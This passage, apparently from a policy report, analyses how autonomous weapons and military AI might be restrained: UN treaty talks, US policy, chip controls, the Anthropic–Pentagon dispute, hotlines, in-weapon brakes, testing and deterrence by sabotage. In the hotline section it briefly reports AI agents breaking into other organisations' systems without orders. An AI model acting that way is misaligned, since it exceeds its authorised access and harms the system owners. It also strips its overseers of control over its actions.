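States reached agreement by weakening the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike.

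Some of these cuts weaken specific steps of the correction loop. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what a system did and why, so without it they may never find out whether software caused a wrongful strike. With design and development left out, the text would cover how states use autonomous weapons but not which ones they build. A duty to check every AI-selected target would have been the greatest burden on armies, because they bought targeting software largely for its speed.

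### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are recommendations, so states can vote for them without taking on a legal obligation. When the full Assembly adopted an earlier one in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). The United States, Israel and India did not vote against it, although Human Rights Watch says all three have repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations in Geneva.

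The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On the first day Russia delayed the meeting by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). At about half past four on Saturday morning, delegates compromised by agreeing to "develop" a text. They chose that word because some of them would not accept "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

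Under the new mandate, described in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how to apply and implement the law of war for autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. They must decide by consensus, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. One state can therefore block the text or the recommendation that it be binding.

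The protocol on blinding lasers took effect in July 1998, almost three years after states adopted it in October 1995. If states adopted a new protocol in 2028 and it took as long, it would apply from about 2031, and only to the states that joined. By comparison, Russia needed roughly two years to go from starting work on autonomous guidance to using the V2U drone in Ukraine.

### Who stood in the way

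News reports differ on who is to blame for blocking negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) attributes the blockage mainly to Russia, the United States and Israel. Antena 3 reports that diplomats accused Russia of stalling on purpose and in bad faith, while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept.

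Both accounts can be true, because obstructing a meeting is different from opposing a treaty. In September the Russian delegate had said there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The American delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Neither government wanted to commit to binding rules. If Russia had been the only obstacle, other states could have made a treaty without it that included the United States. Instead, a treaty would also have to go ahead without the United States and Israel.

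The position of other military powers is less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of new binding law, but also reports that European and NATO states were willing to support a protocol. In the official record from September, the French delegate said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though France would accept whatever could win consensus. China reportedly expressed support for a protocol, or readiness to accept one. In 2021, however, Human Rights Watch listed China as favouring a ban only on using autonomous weapons, which would let it go on developing them.

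The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

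Support for new law has grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour in 2021, and about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva in November 2026. But the governments whose weapons the rules would affect most remain unpersuaded.

### Going around the consensus rule

The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its members last restricted a type of weapon about thirty years ago, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives left behind by war. They agreed to ban blinding lasers, weapons that no major power badly wanted, but any state that values a weapon can veto restrictions on it.

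Some governments defend the rule because it keeps the military powers in the negotiations. In September, India and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums, and India did not want parallel sets of rules. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but inside the convention.

There are at least three ways around a veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members (65) can have a negotiating conference convened that is open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready for negotiations in August, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 in September. Panama suggested exploring this route. Supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, or start an independent process like those that produced the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can agree a treaty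 in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. But In den Bosch told Reuters that a breakaway treaty was a risk, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

A treaty without the main military powers would still bind its members. Most governments have not yet built their forces around autonomous weapons, so they would find it easier to renounce these weapons now than in ten years. Members would also have to decide whether their troops could join allied operations in which American forces used such weapons. That would give the United States a reason to care about a treaty it had not signed.

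Members could also restrict supply, though this would depend more on whether they make drone parts than on how many states join. A treaty that included China and covered components could slow Russian drone production even if Russia stayed out. But a ban on use alone, such as the one China favoured in 2021, would not restrict the trade in components.

Campaigners also hope that a treaty would make autonomous weapons disreputable, so that even non-members hesitate to use them. The record on cluster munitions is discouraging. By 2023 more than a hundred states had renounced these weapons, but the United States, which had not joined the ban, still supplied them to Ukraine. Ukraine and Russia had not joined either. States that border a hostile non-member may also decide that staying in a treaty is too risky, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show.

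### What the law of war already requires

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. These duties fall on people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that the commander remains accountable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

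A soldier who aims at a particular vehicle can judge at that moment whether attacking it is lawful. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement beforehand, for everything the weapon might encounter. Suppose one drone searches a square kilometre of trenches for ten minutes, and another searches 100 square kilometres of suburbs for two hours. The second drone has far more opportunity to meet something the commander did not foresee. Launching the first may therefore be lawful and launching the second unlawful, even if both run the same software.

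The law therefore already limits some uses of autonomous weapons, but it sets no maximum area or time, so commanders could reasonably disagree about the limit. The ICRC wants clearer rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict where and how forces use the rest. Opponents of new law would leave more of these questions to each armed force.

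Many states must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out. The United States never ratified this 1977 treaty. Lawyers designed such reviews for equipment that stays much the same for years, but a software update can change which objects a drone attacks without changing any of its parts. If a manufacturer updates the software every few weeks, a review of the original version is soon out of date. France and the United States told the September meeting that the experts still had to work out how to review modified systems.

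It is hard to tell whether the law of war has restrained military AI. Whether a strike that kills civilians is illegal depends on what the commander knew and expected. To judge the Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, a court would need to know why the operators chose the area and how they expected the software to choose targets within it. Outsiders rarely get that evidence. They also cannot see the attacks that military lawyers prevented, so the law may restrain militaries more often than the public record suggests.

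### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service described it as current policy in 2026. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each attack.

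The directive binds the department's programme managers, who could lose approval for a weapon if they ignored it. But the department's leaders can waive the review by senior officials and could rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever refused a weapon that commanders wanted. A law passed by Congress would be harder to set aside, so the AI rules in the Senate's draft defence bill may matter more than the directive.

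Governments have also tried joint declarations on responsible use. They held a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged the political leaders attending to make laws, arguing that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected would not be enough.

The coalition is right that a declaration without inspections or penalties cannot stop a government that expects to gain by breaking it. Guidelines can still help where states have little to gain from breaking them, for example by spreading better ways to test drones, but they would not persuade an army to give up a drone that works.

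### Controls on chips

Export controls do not require a rival's consent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese military development. The controls bind American companies, which lose sales by complying. China has not agreed to any limit and has a strong incentive to find substitutes.

The government that imposes such controls can also lift them, as Washington partly did in 2025. The controls did not include any Chinese concession on military AI, so relaxing them secured no restraint from China.

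The controls may still have slowed China down. In December 2026, its best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, but no one knows how large the gap would have been without controls. The gap also does not show how many copies of a model the Chinese armed forces can run at once, which depends on how many chips they have. The evidence is clearer for small drones, since Russia still obtains foreign parts for them despite sanctions.

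### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI might limit its military use where governments do not. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). This label lets the government exclude a supplier from military contracts.

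The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

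Each side has a serious argument. If the government can punish a company for stating what its product should not do, other companies will learn to keep quiet about risks they understand better than their customers do. But an army has good reason to avoid a system that its maker could alter or withdraw during an operation, especially when elected officials, not company executives, answer for how the country fights.

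A supplier can enforce limits on how its model is used only if it keeps some power over the model after the sale, for example by training it to refuse certain tasks or by keeping the ability to cut off access. The appeals court accepted that power as grounds for treating Anthropic as a risk. Without that power, a supplier has to rely on the customer's promise to respect the limits, and in this case the customer would not make one.

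Competition weakens a supplier's position further. Suppose that six companies can each provide a suitable model, and that each has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing to support autonomous weapons. The chance that at least one agrees is still about 74 percent. In practice, each refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies, so their choices are not independent. The military can also run open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

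Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in the war against Iran. This does not show that the Pentagon violated either of Anthropic's two limits, because neither concerned war in general. The dispute over those limits is better evidence of how highly the Pentagon values its freedom of action. It was prepared to shut out a leading developer over them, even while hurrying to adopt the latest commercial models.

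### Has any rule made a state give something up?

The entries below are judgements based on the public record. The last column gives an event that would be evidence that the restriction binds.

| Restriction | Present situation | What would show that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No rule exists | A state scraps or redesigns a useful weapon to comply |
| Law of war | A rule exists, but its effect on military AI is mostly hidden | An army withdraws targeting software after a legal review |
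| Directive 3000.09 | A rule exists, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it | Officials refuse a weapon that commanders want |
| Declarations on responsible use | Commitments exist without legal force | A government cancels or changes a programme to comply |
| Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches | Promises exist, and no state is known to have broken one | A state that doubts it could retaliate keeps its promise |
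| Chip export controls | Rules bind sellers while the government maintains them | A rival abandons a military project for lack of chips |
| A supplier's terms of use | The Pentagon refused Anthropic's | An army goes without a capability because no supplier will provide it |

The nuclear promises come closest to a restriction that works. But the states that made them may have wanted to keep people in charge anyway, so their compliance does not show that they gave anything up. Secrecy could also hide successful restrictions in every row, because a government that dropped a weapon on legal advice might never announce it.

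The landmine is a better precedent. It has no software, but it selects and attacks its target without further human action, which makes it a very simple autonomous weapon. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, but allows those that a soldier detonates by command. The 162 states that still accept this rule gave up a useful weapon and kept the version that leaves the decision to a person. A similar rule for drones would be much harder to check. An inspector can see what sets off a mine, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a single setting, which its owner can change after the inspector leaves.

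## Whether resilience measures still limit the damage

Since inspectors cannot catch every violation, states also need ways to limit the harm when a rival breaks a promise or a machine fails. These resilience measures act on different parts of the correction loop. A hotline helps officials trace the cause of an incident sooner, an automatic pause delays irreversible damage, and fixing software flaws gives attackers fewer ways in. Some measures need no cooperation from a rival. For example, a secure retaliatory force lets a government wait out a doubtful alarm, and Horowitz thinks it also makes automated launch less tempting.

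### Human control of nuclear weapons

A person who can refuse to launch may stop a false warning from turning into a nuclear attack. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022. In a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

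The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader than the Lima statement. Suppose software filters satellite data, discards what it classifies as noise and shows a president a single recommended response. If the president then gives the order, the process satisfies the Lima statement but might break the 2022 promise, because no person controlled the analysis. Neither text specifies how long the person must have to decide or what evidence they must see besides the software's output, and neither provides for inspections.

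The present American and Chinese governments appear to accept the principle. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Any such rule would cover a nuclear launch. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained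 how the agreement would work.

Bessent also described the agreement in two inconsistent ways. In one version, people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a person must be involved in launching any "major military operation". If a general orders 500 drones to attack a city and lets them choose their own targets, that order would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. The second version would hardly restrict the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon is setting up.

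Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and should work them out first.

American law offers some support. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A new president cannot drop that policy as easily as a spoken understanding. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 would go beyond nuclear weapons. They would protect human judgment and accountability across the armed forces, and the skills people need to exercise them. Congress had not passed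 either bill by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had "agreed to establish" a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed both points through its state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The dialogue therefore existed by September, but the channel was still only planned.

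The AI hotline between the United States and China may still be only a proposal. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, from early December, notes that neither government has announced whether the channel is operating. The governments had scheduled the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no public account of its results has appeared. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, and officials prepared the second within the two countries' trade talks, so it is unclear whether military officers would help run the channel.

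Bessent said on 10 November that the countries would use it to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems this year. Neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that such a break-in is not a deliberate attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

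A hotline call helps only as far as the other side can believe it. Suppose American officials think an intrusion from China is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. They expect China to call with an explanation after 90 percent of accidents, but to call with a false one after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. A call then lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 50 to 40 percent. Now suppose China also shuts the agents down and hands over their logs, which it would do after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance then falls to 10 percent. An agreement on which records to share could therefore matter more than the hotline itself.

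A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call, although a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008. A government may refuse to talk because it is angry or because its officials have not yet agreed what to say, and both are likely in the first hours of a crisis.

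Other countries want similar arrangements. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism with the United States and Russia at the three-way summit in Shenzhen, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, though the leaders announced no agreement on one. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, The Korea Times reported. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China, saying the two sides "need not agree on everything" to set them up, according to Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*. Governments give up little military advantage by setting up hotlines, so hotlines may be easier to agree on than limits on weapons, but they are of little use in a clash that is over in 90 seconds.

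### Brakes inside the machines

Safeguards that can slow or stop such a clash have to be built into the weapons. Armed forces already use some of these safeguards, while others have only been proposed.

| Brake | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's order to abort an attack | Fielded on some weapons, such as the American Switchblade drone | Needs a working radio link |
| Stopping, or asking for instructions, outside set limits | Required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The software must recognise that it has passed a limit |
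| Shutting down after a set time | Required by treaty for some mines | Does nothing about harm before the time is up |
| A cap on automated responses to a rival | Proposed, with no public agreement | The rival cannot see whether the cap is switched on |
| A joint pause between two rivals' fleets | Proposed, with no public agreement | One side may use the pause to move into a better position |

Jamming is the main problem for an abort order. If each of 200 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving the order, about 10 will carry on with the attack. Engineers could instead design each drone to attack only while it keeps receiving permission. A jammed drone would then stop attacking, but an enemy could defeat the whole force with a transmitter. Both armies in Ukraine have instead been moving towards drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

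Nuclear forces faced the same choice. Test missiles carry a device that lets controllers destroy them in flight, but American nuclear missiles on alert do not, and a president cannot recall one after launch. One reason for leaving the device out is that an enemy who learned its code could use it to destroy the missiles.

A time limit works without a communications link. The 1996 rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. Backup deactivation must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. A similar rule could require an autonomous drone to disarm itself after 20 minutes or on leaving a marked area. Most small drones run out of power quickly anyway, so an army would give up little by accepting the rule, but the rule would also prevent little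 harm. It would matter more for uncrewed boats and submarines, which can wait for weeks.

An automatic pause like the one in the 2010 flash crash would require two rival navies to write compatible rules into their software and trust each other not to remove them. They could test this in peacetime by sending their boats to meet at an agreed place and checking that both sides stop. A successful test would not show what the boats would do in a war, but the pause might still prevent an accident from starting one.

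The models behind some military software are harder to stop than the weapons. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but "released models cannot be recalled", as Metreweli said in the speech reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). The last reliable chance to correct a fault in an open-weight model is therefore before its release.

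### Testing before use

Testing can reveal faults before they harm anyone, but it is slow. If a system goes through n independent trials without failing, its users can be 95 percent confident that it fails less often than once in n/3 trials. To show with that confidence that a targeting program makes a grave error less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials without one. If the developer replaces the model every 30 days and the army starts again each time, it has to run 100 trials a day to finish before the next replacement. Even then, the result holds only if the trials resemble the battlefield, where the enemy will be trying to cause an error.

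The Pentagon has less capacity for this work than it had two years ago. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check, independently of the officials who buy weapons, whether those weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He called much of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.02 percent of the defence budget proposed for 2027.

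The independent testing office lost half its staff shortly before the Pentagon began demanding new commercial AI models within a month of their release. The armed services still do their own testing, and the number of staff is only a rough guide to how many faults testing now misses. But the services want the weapons they test, so an independent office is most useful when a service is in a hurry.

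Governments could make up for some of this by testing models before developers release them. Metreweli asked companies "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers in, and Bessent expected the American-Chinese dialogue to cover testing methods. Funding is small so far. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading public testers, receives the equivalent of 0.004 percent of world spending on AI, according to Constantin. Its tests could show that a model helps people build weapons or escapes its controls, but not whether it can tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle, so a military would still have to test each use itself.

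### Shooting down drones

Defences limit damage even if an adversary breaks its promises, but they have to improve as attacks grow. If a city stops 90 percent of 100 drones, 10 get through. If the attacker sends 300, the city must stop almost 97 percent to let only 10 through.

How long a defender can keep that up depends on cost. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, many times the price of the propeller-driven Shahed drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Ukraine has responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, so its defence can sometimes cost less than Russia's attack. It does not yet have this advantage against the jet-powered drones now hitting Kyiv.

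Faster defence also carries risks. A crew that faces dozens of drones at once has to let software choose what to shoot, and the Patriot's record in Iraq shows that this can lead to friendly aircraft being shot down. Between two countries at peace, automatic air defences would add another machine that reacts to a rival before a person does. Defences that shoot only over a country's own territory carry less of this risk than those on ships in disputed waters.

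### Finding flaws before attackers do

In cyber operations, defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its flaw-finding model Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let them repair their software before others had an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

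A head start of this kind helps some defenders much more than others. If attackers catch up after six months and defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, fewer than 2 percent will still be exposed by then. On a warship or in a hospital, where engineers can update equipment only rarely, repairing just the first half might take the whole six months. Military equipment is often this slow to update.

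Eight months after the programme began, Metreweli described defenders racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and warned of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead". In the same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the country's benefits system, according to Constantin. These statements show that early access for selected organisations has not protected everyone else. They don't show that Glasswing failed, because nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

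Finding flaws one at a time leaves defenders unsure how many remain, but a formal proof can rule out a whole class of them. A programmer states a property, such as that a program never reads memory it should not, and a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the code has that property. Experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

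This could favour defenders permanently, since a better attacking model cannot find a flaw that does not exist. But each proof covers only the property that somebody thought to state. One set of proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Those proofs would not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the software that armies and power companies run, much of which is old and closed to outsiders. Governments have conflicting interests too, because their own intelligence services use some of the flaws that defenders repair.

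### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive safeguard in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all mental work, its rivals would feel threatened because it might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with spying and hidden cyberattacks on the training of the model, then with open attacks on power supplies, and if necessary with missiles against data centres. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the leading powers are already in it.

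A nuclear state can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025), argues that it usually cannot know this well enough. Satellite images can show data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and on experiments inside the laboratories. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign spy agency would have to steal similar data.

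An example with invented numbers shows how poor observation could misdirect attacks on AI projects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are about to produce a decisive advantage, and that a spy agency raises the alarm for 90 percent of those but also for 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three and still miss five dangerous ones.

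Supporters can point out that states have sabotaged each other before without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with force. But the worm only delayed the programme. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and was at war with Iran in 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has ever openly attacked infrastructure on the other's soil, so there is no precedent for how either would react to such an attack.

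MAIM could therefore create the trigger for war that it is meant to remove. If sabotage works only before a rival's breakthrough, a government that suspects one is near is under pressure to strike early, much as Germany was in July 1914. The target could misread a cyberattack on a data centre that also serves its armed forces as preparation for a wider attack, or an accident there as sabotage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce these dangers by stating in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, and by building data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives but also make a missile strike easier to order. Clear rules would help more, provided each side could tell when the other had broken them. That requires knowledge of a rival's projects that Arnold considers unobtainable. If two governments had it, they could also use it to check an agreed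 limit, with much less risk of war.

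## How one would judge which regime a society is in

Judging whether a whole military competition is correctable, strained or uncorrectable is harder than judging how close a rival's AI project is to success, which a government must know to sabotage the project in time. The answer depends on what governments would do in situations that may not have arisen yet. For example, if no government has tried to withdraw a useful military AI system while its rival kept one, nobody can say whether that is possible.

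Failed attempts at correction are also hard to interpret. The Geneva talks have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons. This could mean that states cannot agree on one, or that the main powers have not wanted one so far.

Armed forces keep secret how fast their software reacts and which weapons they have rejected, but they show off new drones to deter enemies and win budgets. News coverage therefore probably shows more of the growth in military AI than of the restraint.

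A period without a runaway clash between autonomous fleets can reflect safety or luck. If the chance of such a clash were 1 percent a year, five years without one would be 95 percent likely. At 10 percent a year, five years without one would still be 59 percent likely. Five such years therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6.

Even a long record of crises does not establish which regime a society is in. Chatham House (2022) notes that experts still debate what counts as a nuclear near miss and whether particular incidents were close calls. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. The record is also biased, because survivors can only observe crises that somebody survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids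 this bias for natural catastrophes by using the ages of planets to set an upper limit of one such event per billion years. Nobody has a comparable outside record for arms competitions.

### Choosing the cases

The most common method is to compare military AI with earlier weapons, but the conclusion can depend on which cases are chosen. Blinding lasers, the 1993 ban on chemical weapons and the US-Russian nuclear limits suggest that states can correct a competition, while the mobilisation plans of 1914, the Baruch Plan and the Soviet germ programme suggest the opposite.

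*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that it draws mainly on nuclear arms control because the stakes are comparable, because AI researchers already know the basic ideas, and because the nuclear record is the longest one of hostile superpowers building trust and verification. The last reason makes sense for designing an agreement, since designers should study what worked, but a case selected for its successes is a poor guide to how often agreements work. The works that Hatz reviews also list differences that could make the nuclear record too encouraging. AI is software, it is advancing at unprecedented speed, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

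Studying only the failures is just as misleading. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a critical level. They kept conditions constant, so nothing pushed the populations towards that level, but 266 of them died out through runs of bad luck. In the data from just before each collapse, many of these populations showed the statistical patterns that are supposed to warn of an approaching threshold. A historian who studies only the arms races that ended in war could likewise find ominous patterns, even if some of those wars came about by chance.

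A fairer comparison would set the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, it might include every weapon that at least two major powers have formally proposed limiting since 1899. Even this would miss weapons that nobody thought worth trying to limit.

Evidence from technologies other than weapons is more hopeful. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that experience refutes the claim that control is futile. In the 1970s, Collingridge, Perrow and others saw civil nuclear power as a leading example of an unmanageable technology, but the article describes its safety record as a remarkable success. It attributes this partly to the small number of sites, their technically competent operators, and layers of safety equipment that stop one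 failure from causing the next.

Nuclear command has some of those features and small drones have almost none. The article finds that risks are hardest to manage when they come from diffuse, expanding and weakly defined capabilities, and much of military AI fits that description. It also finds that correction succeeded only where the damage did not suddenly become irreversible before regulators acted, as when they let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and made manufacturers clean them up later. Historical comparison can therefore suggest which features help or hinder correction, but it cannot give the probability that a new competition has crossed the threshold.

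### Slower recovery from shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that doesn't depend on analogies. They track how quickly a system recovers from shocks. Some systems recover more and more slowly as they approach a threshold, much as a nudged ball takes longer to roll back in a shallow dish than in a deep bowl. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

A simple model shows how this would appear in data. Let x be the distance of some measure, such as tension between two states, from its normal level:

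x(next year) = φ × x(this year) + new shocks

Half of a shock is gone after one year if φ is 0.5, but only after six to seven years if φ is 0.9. As φ rises, each year's value resembles the previous year's more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The swings also get larger because more of each old shock remains when new ones arrive. The variance, a measure of the swings' size, is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it is about four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

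The method has worked on at least one set of human societies. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings in old building timber to count how many trees people in the American Southwest felled each year over eight centuries. The societies went through five major transformations in that time, and signs of slower recovery built up for decades before four of them. The paper estimates the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at about 0.4 percent.

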